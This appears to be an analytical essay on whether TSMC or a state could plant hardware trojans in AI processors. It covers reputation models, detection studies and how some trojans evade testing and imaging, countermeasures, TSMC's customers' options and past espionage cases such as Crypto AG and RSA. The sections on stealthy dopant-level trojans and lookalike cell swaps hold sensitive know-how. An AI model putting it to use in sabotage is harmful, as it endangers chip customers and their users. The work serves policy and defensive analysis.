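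However, the same psychology could make a foundry more cautious if exposure is unlikely, because its managers might exaggerate the risk. Under the formula and setting that Saad and colleagues used in their main example, a person treats a 10% chance as if it were about 22%. A manager who judged exposure this way would demand about $60 billion to tamper in the worked example, instead of $27.6 billion.

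The model has a serious gap as evidence about whether TSMC would tamper, because its manufacturer must insert a trojan. With a fine of 8, the manufacturer loses 2.19 units on average even when it plays as well as it can. A real company in that position would leave the chip alone. The break-even fine is therefore probably the most useful result, since a manufacturer free to abstain would do so if the fine were any higher.

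The model's other omissions mostly concern the penalty. The buyer receives everything the manufacturer loses, whereas the profits TSMC lost after a scandal would go largely to its competitors. Finding a trojan also proves the manufacturer's guilt in the model, so it has no counterpart to q. No government backs the manufacturer, and the players meet only once. Saad and colleagues had no real data on damage, so they chose illustrative figures.

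Later work fills some of these gaps. *Think Smart, Play Dumb*, a thesis on deception in trojan testing, uses a repeated game. Sarihi and colleagues describe a game of this kind in which the buyer first studies the manufacturer's habits, which the manufacturer can exploit by playing clumsily at first and saving its better strategy for later. Similarly, a foundry could deliver clean chips for years and tamper only with an important order, which would be milking its reputation in Shapiro's sense.

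In Sarihi and colleagues' own version, the tester does not know whether the chip contains a trojan. This is closer to a real customer's position, but they use the model to compare detection tools, not to study when a manufacturer would choose to be honest. Other researchers have built games that are not zero-sum, in which the attacker can choose not to attack and may escape blame for a trojan that the tester finds. None of these models includes a realistic figure for what TSMC or a government would gain or lose.

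### Short horizons, war and very large gains

Fear of losing future business deters only those who expect to have some. Klein and Leffler show in a footnote what happens if everyone knows the date on which a company will close. In its last period the company has no later sales to lose, so it cheats, and buyers refuse to pay for quality. The company then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before that either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so buyers can't trust the company even in the present.

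This requires a known date. If buyers know only that the company will close some day, the prospect of further sales can still keep it honest, though less reliably. Suppose TSMC's business had a 10% chance of ending in each future year for unrelated reasons. Its managers would then have to discount future profits at roughly 20% instead of 10%. L would fall from $276 billion to $138 billion, and their threshold from $27.6 billion to $13.8 billion.

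Managers also have shorter time horizons than companies. An executive two years from retirement may care about TSMC's profits in 2040 out of loyalty or because they own many shares, but they will not be running the company then. The condition for the foundry treats TSMC as a single person who lives forever, so it probably overstates how much TSMC's managers fear a distant scandal.

The prospect of war could shorten everyone's time horizon. Suppose a state expects a war in two years that will permanently shut down TSMC's factories. Exposure before then could cost TSMC only two years of reduced profits, worth about $48 billion. For the state that bears a twentieth of the loss, the threshold falls from $2.4 billion to $1.2 billion. If it also expects its enemies to be doing all they can against it by the time they learn of the trojan, the threat of retaliation adds no deterrence, and the threshold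 drops to about $240 million.

The gain from tampering may rise at the same time, because a circuit that could shut down an enemy's AI processors would be worth far more during a war than in peacetime. A state could plant it years in advance and leave it dormant, and the chips would stay in the enemy's data centres even after deliveries from Taiwan had stopped. Using the circuit might well expose it, but the processors would already be shut down and TSMC might have no business left to lose, so fear of exposure is the weakest deterrent during a war, when sabotage would do the most harm.

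Even in peacetime, some gains may be too large for fear of exposure to outweigh. If exposure destroyed all of TSMC's profits forever, L would be $552 billion under the worked example's assumptions. With a 10% chance of exposure, that loss would deter the company only from tampering that gained it less than about $55 billion. A government that thought a trojan could decide a war, or give it a lasting lead in AI, might value the trojan at more than that.

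Klein and Leffler expected reputation not to deter cheating where a cheating firm could expand output at little extra cost. Trojans can come close to meeting this condition, because once a saboteur has altered a mask, every chip printed with it carries the change. But more altered chips also give investigators more chances to find the change, since they need to take apart only one.

Klein and Leffler give money as an example of a product with this problem. Printing more costs almost nothing, and the temptation to do so is so great that governments generally supply money themselves instead of relying on a private issuer's reputation. A government could in principle make its own most sensitive chips too, but few could afford a plant for the most advanced ones.

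## Whether tampering would be found and traced to the foundry

The worked example depended on invented figures for the chance that tampering becomes public and the chance that investigators then identify the state behind it. Nobody can estimate either from past cases, because there is no confirmed case of a foundry trojan. Researchers have instead built trojans to see whether tests would catch them, and taken ordinary chips apart to see how well they could spot differences from the design. Their results give some evidence about the first probability but very little about the second.

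### Trojans that ordinary tests miss

A trojan has to get past both tests of how the chip behaves and inspection of how it is built. A trojan that is harder to detect with one of these checks tends to be easier to detect with the other.

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014), an extended version of a 2013 paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues tried to design tampering that inspection would miss. They altered the doping of existing transistors, meaning the traces of other elements that determine how each part of the silicon conducts. They added no gates or wires, so every wiring layer still matched the design. They tampered with a random-number generator derived from one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors and with a component used in encryption. They argued that the change would not be revealed by close optical inspection or by comparison with a "golden chip", a sample the customer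 knows to be clean.

In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed that changes to a chip's doping can be seen. They took a chip that used doping to hide its circuits, stripped it down to the layer where the wiring meets the transistors, and could tell the kinds of doping apart under an electron microscope. However, this layer can need up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer, so finding a dopant-level trojan takes a lot of work.

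Such a trojan is also more likely to show up in ordinary tests, as Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) noted in *A2*. A saboteur who can only alter existing circuits will struggle to build a sophisticated trigger. Yang and colleagues instead added a tiny analogue circuit, as small as a single gate, to an empty spot on a finished layout. It reacts only to an unusual pattern of activity, which a specially written program can produce, and then gives that program the powers of the operating system. They had a processor made with this trojan. The trojan worked, and a varied set of benchmark programs did not set it off.

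Thacker had this trojan in mind when he doubted that technical checks would help. It is good evidence that testing can fail, but weaker evidence about AI processors. Yang and colleagues attacked a small open-source design, and they acknowledged that a public specification makes it easier to work out which wires to tap. A saboteur at a foundry would normally start with a file of polygons and have to work out what they do. But Yang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the customer's tests, whereas a foundry that tests wafers for its customers could know a good deal about them.

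### Comparing chips with their designs

The most informative public trial of inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented in 2023 by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They had four chips, made on processes from 90 to 28 nanometres, and the chips' layout files. They could not add trojans to finished chips, so a "red team" altered the files instead. It made ten changes per chip at random places, adding or replacing standard cells, which are the small ready-made circuits in a foundry's library.

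A "blue team", which did not know where the changes were, removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Its software then compared the pictures with the files cell by cell.

| Process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Time to photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
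| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found every added cell but missed three of the six replacements on the 28-nanometre chip, its only misses. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, 161 of them because of dust or debris, but a person could check that many by eye. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Puschner speaks of "cautious optimism", and the team expected to do better with a clean room and a microscope designed for chips.

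The trial was easier than a real search because the changes were chosen at random, whereas a saboteur would pick changes that are hard to see. Research on detection often has a related weakness. Sarihi and colleagues point out that researchers tend to tune their detectors on benchmark circuits in which they already know the trojan's size and location. An inspector at a real company would not know whether there was a trojan at all.

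In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same pictures to see what a cleverer saboteur could have done. They looked for pairs of cells that do different things but look alike, and found some at all four process sizes. Most were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. By their measure, five pairs were identical at 28 nanometres, one at 40 and one at 90. The closest pair at 65 nanometres differed slightly.

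Dorschel and colleagues then designed, but did not manufacture, two versions of a small processor in which swapping two or three such cells gave every program the highest privileges. This trojan has no trigger, so it would be noticeable as soon as a program did something that the processor should have blocked. A stealthier one would need many more swaps. Still, they thought that one person with access to the files could make the change, and that the foundry's normal procedures would carry it through to the finished chip.

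With better software, they also found all 40 of the original changes in the same images, including the three that the blue team had missed. Designers can deal with the lookalikes by leaving those cells out of their designs, so that any that turn up later will stand out. At 28 nanometres this meant avoiding nine types of cell, and the penalty in chip area, speed or power was less than 0.05%.

### From 28 nanometres to AI processors

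Neither study tested a process smaller than 28 nanometres, a generation that TSMC introduced in 2011. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike on newer processes, because tighter packing forces them into more regular patterns. They base this prediction on four cell libraries, only one of them for a 28-nanometre process.

Chip size is a more certain problem. The blue team needed 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. A large AI processor covers about 800 square millimetres. At the same pace, one microscope would take nearly three and a half years to photograph it, and 40 microscopes would take about a month. Smaller features also need sharper pictures, which take longer. If the rate of false alarms stayed the same, checking a chip with 100 million cells would produce about 25,000 false alarms.

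Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2023) conclude that inspecting a modern chip completely is infeasible, so it is nearly impossible to know whether a foundry has altered the design. This must be right for most of TSMC's customers. But Nvidia or a large intelligence agency could afford 40 microscopes, and could save time by concentrating on the parts of the chip that handle privileges and encryption keys.

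X-rays might eventually make it possible to check a chip without destroying it. In 2024, a team at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, enough to show the wiring of a commercial chip made on a 7-nanometre process. But according to the institute's *New X-ray world record*, the team cut a piece less than 5 micrometres across from the chip and imaged it with X-rays from a particle accelerator. Such methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection, as Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*.

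Laboratory instruments are improving from a much lower base. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes one that took just over ten hours to image about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip, equivalent to a cube with sides of less than 11 micrometres. The same task took 240 hours with an older detector.

The package around an AI processor is also hard to inspect. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) uses an older Nvidia processor, the Tesla P100, as an example of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. The scans had resolutions of 1.28 and 0.7 micrometres, more than a hundred times coarser than the Swiss images. Even the fine wiring that connects the chips inside the package was hard to see, and the larger metal bumps distorted the images.

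Electrical measurements are much cheaper than imaging. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) recommends keeping imaging for a few suspect chips and screening the rest by how they draw power. This could catch a batch that differs from the others. It is less promising against a changed mask, which would put the trojan in every chip and might leave no clean one for comparison. Yang and colleagues also designed their trojan to draw so little power that the processor's normal fluctuations would hide it.

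A saboteur could therefore reasonably expect a small, well-chosen trojan in a 5-nanometre processor to get past a customer's routine checks, though nobody has the data to estimate how likely that is.

### Why a find may not settle blame

Tampering is exposed only if someone finds the change, shows that it was deliberate, and tells the public. If the chances of these steps were 30%, 50% and 60% (invented figures), each assuming that the previous steps had succeeded, the chance of exposure would be 9%. Even someone who could prove tampering might not disclose it. A designer might be reluctant to tell its customers that thousands of chips it had already sold contained a trojan. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep the discovery secret and watch who used the trojan.

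Using the trojan might not expose it either. While Thacker was writing his commentary, attackers took over large numbers of webcams and video recorders and used them to knock out a major internet service. They got in through default passwords, but Thacker remarked that a trojan could make much the same attack possible. Victims of a hardware trojan would probably look for a software weakness first, and might well find one and stop looking.

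It can be hard to prove that a fault was deliberate. If one chip has a fault and the next ten do not, the cause is probably dust or a processing error. A fault that appears in every chip must come from the masks, the process settings or the design, but any of these can contain honest mistakes. A single inverted gate, for example, is the sort of error engineers make. It would look more suspicious if it switched off the processor's privilege checks, but that could also be an accident. TSMC's managers could claim that a trojan was a defect, and a designer that had made an embarrassing mistake would have a motive to accuse the foundry of tampering.

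The layout file that the designer sent is the best evidence of where a change came from. If the chip matches the file, the trojan was there before the foundry received it, and suspicion falls on the design team, its software or a supplier of circuit blocks. If the chip differs from the file, the change was made later, but the culprit could still be a hacker who altered the file on its way to TSMC or in TSMC's storage, someone who prepared the masks, a process engineer, or TSMC's managers. The designer may also lack a complete file to compare with the chip, because TSMC itself merges some suppliers' blocks into the layout.

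*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a 2025 white paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST, rates designers as more dangerous than manufacturers. On its scale of 0 to 10, a conspiracy that includes the designer, the integrator who assembles the circuit blocks, and the manufacturer scores 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These scores only rank the conspiracies by severity. Rekhi and colleagues reason that a designer knows the chip well enough to choose a very rare trigger, while a manufacturer has to add circuitry that inspectors could notice. The swaps that Dorschel and colleagues found weaken the point about manufacturers, because they add no circuitry.

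Rekhi and colleagues also hold that a trojan can enter a chip only before packaging. On that view, the packager could not have altered the silicon. It could still mount a different chip or an extra one, and a CoWoS package contains enough parts to make that worth checking. TSMC often does the packaging as well, so a customer might not care whether the tampering happened during fabrication or packaging.

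Customers might well leave TSMC even if its managers were innocent. They care about whether their next order will be free of tampering, and a technician who altered one order could have altered others. Evidence that the managers knew nothing might reassure a court more than it would reassure Nvidia, because it would mean TSMC's controls had failed.

The state that paid the technician could still stay hidden. Examining a chip may reveal what changed and roughly at which stage, but not who ordered it. Investigators would need bank transfers, messages, a confession or a defector, and the technician may have dealt only with a middleman who lied about their employer. The 50% chance of identification in the worked example therefore seems high. TSMC also holds much of the relevant evidence, including the masks and the access logs, so a government that doubted the company would also doubt its investigation.

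### Raising the chance of exposure

In Communications of the ACM, Thacker proposed an independent monitor that both the foundry and its customers would trust. He compared it to the third parties that oversee financial contracts and compliance with nuclear treaties. He did not specify the monitor's tasks. The most useful would probably be to compare each customer's layout with the data TSMC uses to make the masks, after TSMC's software has made its corrections. The monitor would need to understand those corrections well enough to recognise an illegitimate change. It would also hold every customer's secrets, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

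Destructive inspection of randomly chosen chips needs less cooperation. A customer can buy its own processors back on the open market, so TSMC cannot know which ones will be inspected. One sample is enough to catch an altered mask, provided the inspector can see the change. If only 1% of the chips carry the change, a customer has to take apart about 300 to have a 95% chance of including a bad one, which is hardly practical given the price of AI processors and the time imaging takes. Taking more samples does not help if the change looks the same as the correct circuit, so this kind of inspection is worth paying for only if the chip's designers avoid lookalike cells.

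Some measures would help more with assigning blame for tampering than with detecting it. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Naci Cankaya, who writes about verifying AI agreements, proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to its production records. TSMC would run its list of chip serial numbers through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, and publish only the fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the list, but it would no longer match if anyone later changed an entry. The proposal is meant to stop insiders or governments from covering up chip smuggling and secret data centres.

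The proposed scheme covers how many chips TSMC made and which ones, but not what is inside them. TSMC and its customers could use the same method for layout files, mask data and the logs of who changed them. Neither side could then swap a file after a scandal, and investigators could see at which step the chip began to differ from the design. The obvious weakness is that the record could be false from the start. Cankaya considers this far-fetched for chip counts, but it is a more serious worry with trojans, because the saboteur may control the log from the first day. Even so, a foundry that committed to altered mask data would be preserving evidence against itself, if a court or an inspector could ever make it disclose the file.

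Split manufacturing aims to prevent tampering rather than detect it. One foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a second plant adds the upper wiring, so the first foundry doesn't see the complete circuit and has trouble choosing a useful place for a trojan. It may still be able to guess some of the missing connections, because design software tends to put connected cells close together. The second plant must work on the first one's wafers with great precision. Few plants could do this for TSMC's newest processes, and the customer would lose the convenience of having one company responsible for the result.

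The US government has tried buying from plants that it vets. The Department of Defense began its Trusted Foundry programme in 2004 with IBM, whose chip plants passed to GlobalFoundries in 2015. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes of 7 nanometres and below, which left the programme without a source of the most advanced chips. The government has since looked for ways to check chips from plants it does not control. In 2024 it also awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for defence under a programme called Secure Enclave. The research efforts that Rekhi and colleagues list include Automated Implementation of Secure Silicon, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. These programmes matter for weapons but do little for a company whose AI processor only TSMC can make in quantity.

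The most ambitious proposals are for verifying international agreements on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that any cheating will be by well-resourced states. It suggests tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, sending international inspectors to count them in data centres, and installing cameras to make sure they stay there. It also discusses chips that report their own location, and "mutually trusted" data centres that every party considers secure.

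Counting chips does not reveal a trojan, but a treaty that relied on chips to report their own location would give both sides a reason to inspect the foundry as well, because such a chip is useful only if it contains the right circuit and nothing that lets its maker fake the report. Scher and Thiergart stress that many of these mechanisms need years of development and much political will. Their simplest suggestion, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, could start sooner. It would work better against a plot that needed many employees than against a technician acting alone.

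### Which checks work against a state

Most of the measures work better against a state's spy inside the company than against managers acting under a state's pressure, because in the first case the company has a strong incentive to help with the search.

| Measure | If a state has a secret recruit | If a state forces the managers to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor | Works if it checks mask data, not just procedures | Works only if the state cannot also pressure or expel the monitor |
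| Random destructive inspection | Works for visible changes | Works equally well if the laboratory is beyond the state's reach |
| Published commitments | Make it hard for the recruit to erase traces afterwards | Protect old records, but managers could falsify new ones |
| Split manufacturing | Makes a useful trojan harder to design | Works unless the state controls both plants or obtains the full design |
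| Government-vetted foundry | Vetting may screen out some recruits | Guards against foreign governments, but not the one that does the vetting |
| Joint international inspection | Gives rival states a chance to find the change | Works if rivals inspect too and the host cannot keep them out |

A vetted American plant would reassure the Pentagon, but a buyer in Beijing, or even Berlin, might trust it less than TSMC. Joint inspection avoids this problem because it does not depend on any one government's honesty. If Chinese and American engineers examined the same masks, each side would look for the other's trojans. But they would also learn a lot about the world's most valuable chip designs, so Nvidia and TSMC would both have strong reasons to object.

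Destructive inspection abroad is the only measure in the table that a customer can start without anyone's permission. But it might not reveal which state ordered the trojan, so on its own it would not deter a state that would welcome TSMC's ruin.

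## What exposure would cost TSMC

If someone proved that TSMC had shipped altered chips, many of its customers would want to leave. The claim that exposure would ruin the company assumes that they could leave, and that they would still want to once they had another supplier. The market for advanced chips gives reason to doubt the first assumption, and the experience of other suppliers whose products were used for espionage gives some reason to doubt the second.

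### Where customers could go

TSMC took in nearly $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung, the second-largest foundry, took in $3.26 billion, according to the TrendForce figures that 蘇 reported. The ten largest foundries had combined revenue of $53.49 billion, so the other nine together took in about a third as much as TSMC. If a tenth of TSMC's business moved to Samsung, Samsung's foundry revenue would more than double.

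These figures include older kinds of chip, which several suppliers can make. For the newest processes, Samsung and Intel are the only companies outside China whose factories might soon take over some of TSMC's work.

Samsung's hopes depend on a new plant in Taylor, Texas, where it has a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla. Farooqui (2026) reported in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* that production there had started early, although this was probably only a trial run. A month later, Liang (2026) wrote in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that Tesla's delivery schedule and possible orders from the chip designer Broadcom depended on whether the plant could mass-produce 2-nanometre chips. Samsung has had trouble with yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* links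 those problems to the Tesla deal.

Nvidia already works with Samsung on LPUs, processors specialised for running language models. But EMSNow's *TSMC on Terafab* reports that when an analyst asked about this, Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said TSMC was working with its customer on the next generation of LPUs.

Intel has made advanced chips for decades, but mostly for its own products. On 18 November 2026, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for its 18A process, Stan (2026) reported in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*. The unnamed customer will use an improved version, 18A-P, which has been in risk production (small batches made to prove that a process works) since June. The Japanese designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel did not explain how the two deals differ. Intel has not disclosed the volume or start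 date either, so in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, 박 (2026) thought it too early to judge what the contract would add to revenue.

Intel's foundry business still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even after a 40% cut in the cost of making 18A chips (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Its next process, 14A, should reach high-volume production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). Packaging may be easier to move than wafer production. Microsoft has become the first named outside customer for EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS (凤凰网, 2026, *英特尔代工业务迎来关键里程碑！陈立武：18A芯片工艺签下首家外部客户*).

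Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government support, is further behind and has never made chips in volume. It made its first trial 2-nanometre transistors in Hokkaido in 2025 and planned to start mass production in 2027.

Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant in Texas, has a target of one million wafers a month, but trial runs would produce only 3,000. *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* (Tom's Hardware) puts the initial investment at $16.8 billion, less than a third of what TSMC may spend on plants and equipment in 2026 alone. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) mentions test chips in 2027 and a 2028 timeline. EMSNow gives a start of around 2029, which seems more plausible for a company that has never run a chip plant.

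Terafab might not free its customers from TSMC. It will license Intel's 14A process, but its managers have also held talks with TSMC, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). TSMC would not license its own technology, but it could help build and maintain the plant and rent some of the capacity in return. TSMC's engineers would then be working in a plant that a customer had chosen out of fear of TSMC.

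Chinese foundries have little to offer Nvidia. Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *‘Not afraid’: TSMC brushes off mainland chip rivals amid AI boom* that they have been expanding mainly in older processes. An American company worried about trojans would also be unlikely to move its AI processors to a foundry in Shanghai.

Anyone who wanted more capacity than these companies have would need to build it. On TSMC's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Wei said that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring up to full production (Mujtaba, *TSMC's CEO Calls Intel a Formidable Competitor*). Wei has an interest in discouraging competitors, but two recent projects support the estimate. Samsung announced its Taylor plant in November 2021 and was only starting production there almost five years later. TSMC took about four and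 a half years from announcing its first Arizona plant to making chips there in volume.

### Moving a design to another foundry

A customer that finds capacity elsewhere still has to adapt its chip. Its description in a hardware language mostly carries over. But TSMC's cell libraries fit only TSMC's processes, so the back-end team has to place and route the whole design again with the new foundry's cells and check that every signal arrives on time. The customer also needs versions of the licensed circuit blocks, such as memory interfaces, that work on the new process. It then has to order new masks, wait several months for the first chips, and repeat both steps if those chips contain a mistake.

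Tesla has accepted the extra work of having two versions of AI5, its next processor for cars, one to be made by TSMC and the other by Samsung. Musk has said that the versions will differ slightly because each foundry translates a design into physical form differently. Samsung had finished designing its version by July 2026, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). A company that has already paid for two versions could shift orders between foundries much faster than one that would first need a second version designed, but only as far as the second foundry has spare capacity.

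A chip designer can switch foundries quickly when the new foundry is ready. In late 2021, Qualcomm launched a phone processor made by Samsung, and less than six months later it launched an improved version made by TSMC. Qualcomm must have started the move well before the first launch, but the whole process probably took much less time than building a plant.

Apple's departure from Samsung is a better guide to what happens when a customer stops trusting a supplier. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, needed about five years to leave. It sued Samsung in April 2011 for copying the iPhone, while Samsung was making the iPhone's processors. The first iPhone with a TSMC processor went on sale in September 2014. Samsung still made some of the processors for the 2015 model, and TSMC became the only supplier in 2016.

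Apple was also moving to a foundry that was eager for its business and could expand to take it. If TSMC lost its customers' trust, they would all look for capacity at once, and Samsung and Intel could choose among them. Nvidia might get capacity early, but a small designer of AI chips might wait years.

### Punishing a supplier that customers need

TSMC's dominance gives it more to lose, but also means that customers could leave only slowly. If they took four years to leave but then left for good, the $276 billion loss in the worked example would still have a present value of about $189 billion. The loss would be far smaller if TSMC could win them back during those four years, so the strength of the deterrent depends largely on whether customers would still want to leave once other chipmakers had the capacity to serve them.

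A cloud company that stopped buying TSMC's chips after a tampering scandal would fall behind competitors that kept buying them. TSMC might also be able to replace its business. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all struggle to get enough capacity from TSMC for their central processors, the analyst Ben Bajarin said in comments carried by 凤凰网. If one of them cancelled an order, TSMC might be able to sell the capacity to another at the same price. It couldn't do this if the scandal frightened off every large buyer, but each of them would have a reason to let the others leave first.

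Even Intel, which wants to replace TSMC, was one of its ten largest customers in June 2026, Wei told shareholders, according to KrASIA's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*. All the main chips in Nvidia's newest AI system, including its graphics processors, central processors and network switches, came from TSMC, so Nvidia could not escape the problem by having just one of them made elsewhere.

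Customers using TSMC's older processes can leave more easily because UMC, GlobalFoundries and others make similar chips, though a carmaker may still need a year or more to approve the same part from a different plant. These older processes bring in only about a fifth of TSMC's wafer revenue.

Short of leaving, the largest customers could demand lower prices, their own inspectors in TSMC's plants, or production in Arizona under American supervision. TSMC would find these demands hard to refuse. They might cost it several percentage points of profit margin, which would hurt but not come close to ruining it. Its managers seem to take such long-term risks seriously. Wei told the same shareholders' meeting that TSMC would not suddenly raise prices by 400%, as memory-chip makers had, because it valued customer trust and sustainability more. He also gave a more ordinary reason, that high component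 prices were hurting sales of electronics.

TSMC might also have to pay to replace the altered chips, because a software update can't remove an unwanted circuit, though it might avoid setting it off if engineers knew the trigger. Two accidents give an idea of the possible cost. Intel set aside $475 million in 1994 to replace Pentium processors that made rare errors in division, and its revenue grew strongly the following year. In early 2019, a bad batch of a light-sensitive chemical ruined wafers at one of TSMC's plants. TSMC expected this to reduce its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million, and its customers stayed.

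A trojan in an AI processor could cost far more, since Nvidia sells its processors for several times what TSMC charges to make them. If Nvidia had to replace $50 billion worth of processors, its losses could exceed everything TSMC had earned from the product. How much of that TSMC would owe depends on contracts that neither company publishes. Foundries normally limit their liability, but a court might not enforce the limit if TSMC's managers had approved the tampering.

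### How customers treated other suppliers

No foundry has faced this kind of exposure, but spies have used or penetrated several other companies that customers trusted with their security. The table gives the main facts about five of them.

| Company | What came out | From act to exposure | Cost to the company | Cost to the state behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG (Switzerland) | The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and sold weakened encryption machines | 50 years (1970 to 2020), with partial exposure in the 1990s | At least half a dozen governments cancelled or suspended contracts in the 1990s; a successor dismissed most of its staff in 2020 | Embarrassment, after the operation had ended |
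| RSA (United States) | Its software used a random-number generator that probably contained an NSA back door; RSA denies having known | About 9 years (2004 to 2013) | Speakers boycotted its conference; no clear loss of business | A withdrawn standard and lasting distrust of the NSA's proposals |
| Cisco (United States) | The NSA intercepted its equipment in transit and added implants | At least 4 years (2010 or earlier to 2014) | Lower orders in several countries, partly for other reasons | Damage to American technology exports that is hard to measure |
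| Gemalto (Netherlands) | American and British agencies hacked it to steal encryption keys for SIM cards; Gemalto disputes how many they got | 4 to 5 years (2010–11 to 2015) | A fall of about 8% in its shares in early trading | No sanctions |
| Gold Apollo (Taiwan) | Israeli agents hid explosives in pagers sold under its brand | Probably under 2 years, ending when Israel chose (2024) | Police searches and bad publicity; no published figure for lost sales | Criticism, but no sanctions over the attack |

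Crypto AG is the closest parallel to tampering by TSMC's own management. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, bought the company for about $5.75 million in 1970, as the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed in February 2020. Most employees did not know who owned it. More than 120 countries bought its encryption machines, and in the 1980s they accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded.

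The first serious warning came in 1992, when Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of espionage. Bühler had known nothing of the secret, but he began to speak publicly about it after his release, and the Baltimore Sun published a detailed account in 1995. Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia were among the governments that cancelled or suspended contracts. Iran had the most reason to be suspicious, but it resumed buying almost at once, according to a CIA history that the Post obtained. The company stayed in business for more than 20 years afterwards.

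Fear of exposure led one of the owners, the BND, to sell its share to the CIA in 1993. The CIA had much the same information but judged the risk acceptable and stayed until 2018, by which time the business had been shrinking for years. The full story came out in 2020, after the owners had already benefited from the operation. At a 10% discount rate, a loss 50 years away counts for less than 1% of the same loss today.

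RSA sold encryption software, so it too depended on customers' trust. In 2004 it made a random-number generator called Dual EC the default in one of its products. The NSA had promoted Dual EC, and in 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers showed that its designer could have kept a secret key to predict its output. RSA still left it as the default until September 2013, when documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden made such a back door seem much more likely. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under the contract that made Dual EC the default.

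The sum was tiny compared with the value of RSA, which EMC had bought for about $2.1 billion in 2006. RSA denied that it had ever agreed to weaken its products. If that is true, its managers never weighed the payment against the risk of ruin because they did not realise the risk existed. A foundry could make the same mistake if a government asked it to include a circuit for an innocent-sounding purpose, such as testing or export control.

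RSA's customers were forgiving. Some well-known speakers withdrew from its 2014 conference, but the conference still drew a large crowd. A group of investors bought the company in 2020 for $2.075 billion, close to what it sold for in 2006, though less after inflation. The NSA may have lost more than RSA did. The standards agency NIST withdrew Dual EC in 2014, and in 2018 the international standards body ISO rejected two encryption methods from the NSA, partly because experts from allied countries no longer trusted the NSA.

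Cisco and Gemalto are closer to the case of a foreign spy inside TSMC, because neither company appears to have known. A 2010 NSA document that became public in May 2014 included photographs of staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later began shipping equipment for sensitive customers to misleading addresses. Its orders had already fallen 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia in one quarter of 2013, after Snowden's first disclosures. China's central government had 60 Cisco products on its approved purchasing list in 2012 and had removed them all by late 2014.

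Yet Cisco's total revenue fell only 3%, to $47.1 billion, in the financial year that ended in July 2014, and rose to $49.2 billion the year after. Some of the fall had ordinary causes, such as weak demand in developing countries. Most of Cisco's customers were in places where the NSA was not the main worry, or where the alternative was a Chinese company they trusted even less.

Gemalto's case ended even sooner. The Intercept published the story on 19 February 2015, and within a week Gemalto acknowledged that an attack had probably taken place but denied that it led to a massive theft of keys. The French defence company Thales agreed to buy Gemalto in 2017 for about €4.8 billion, after several profit warnings that Gemalto blamed on weak sales of SIM and bank cards.

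Gold Apollo had even less control over what happened to the pagers that carried its brand. Its founder, Hsu Ching-kuang, said a Hungarian company, BAC Consulting, had made them under licence. The pagers exploded across Lebanon on 17 September 2024, killing at least 12 people and injuring nearly 3,000, most of them connected to Hezbollah. Taiwanese prosecutors closed their investigation two months later without charging anyone.

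Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, then acknowledged that he had approved the attack. Israel had never meant to hide the tampering after using it, so a high chance of exposure did not deter it. Israel also bore none of Gold Apollo's losses. A state that planted a shutdown circuit in AI processors before a war might reason the same way.

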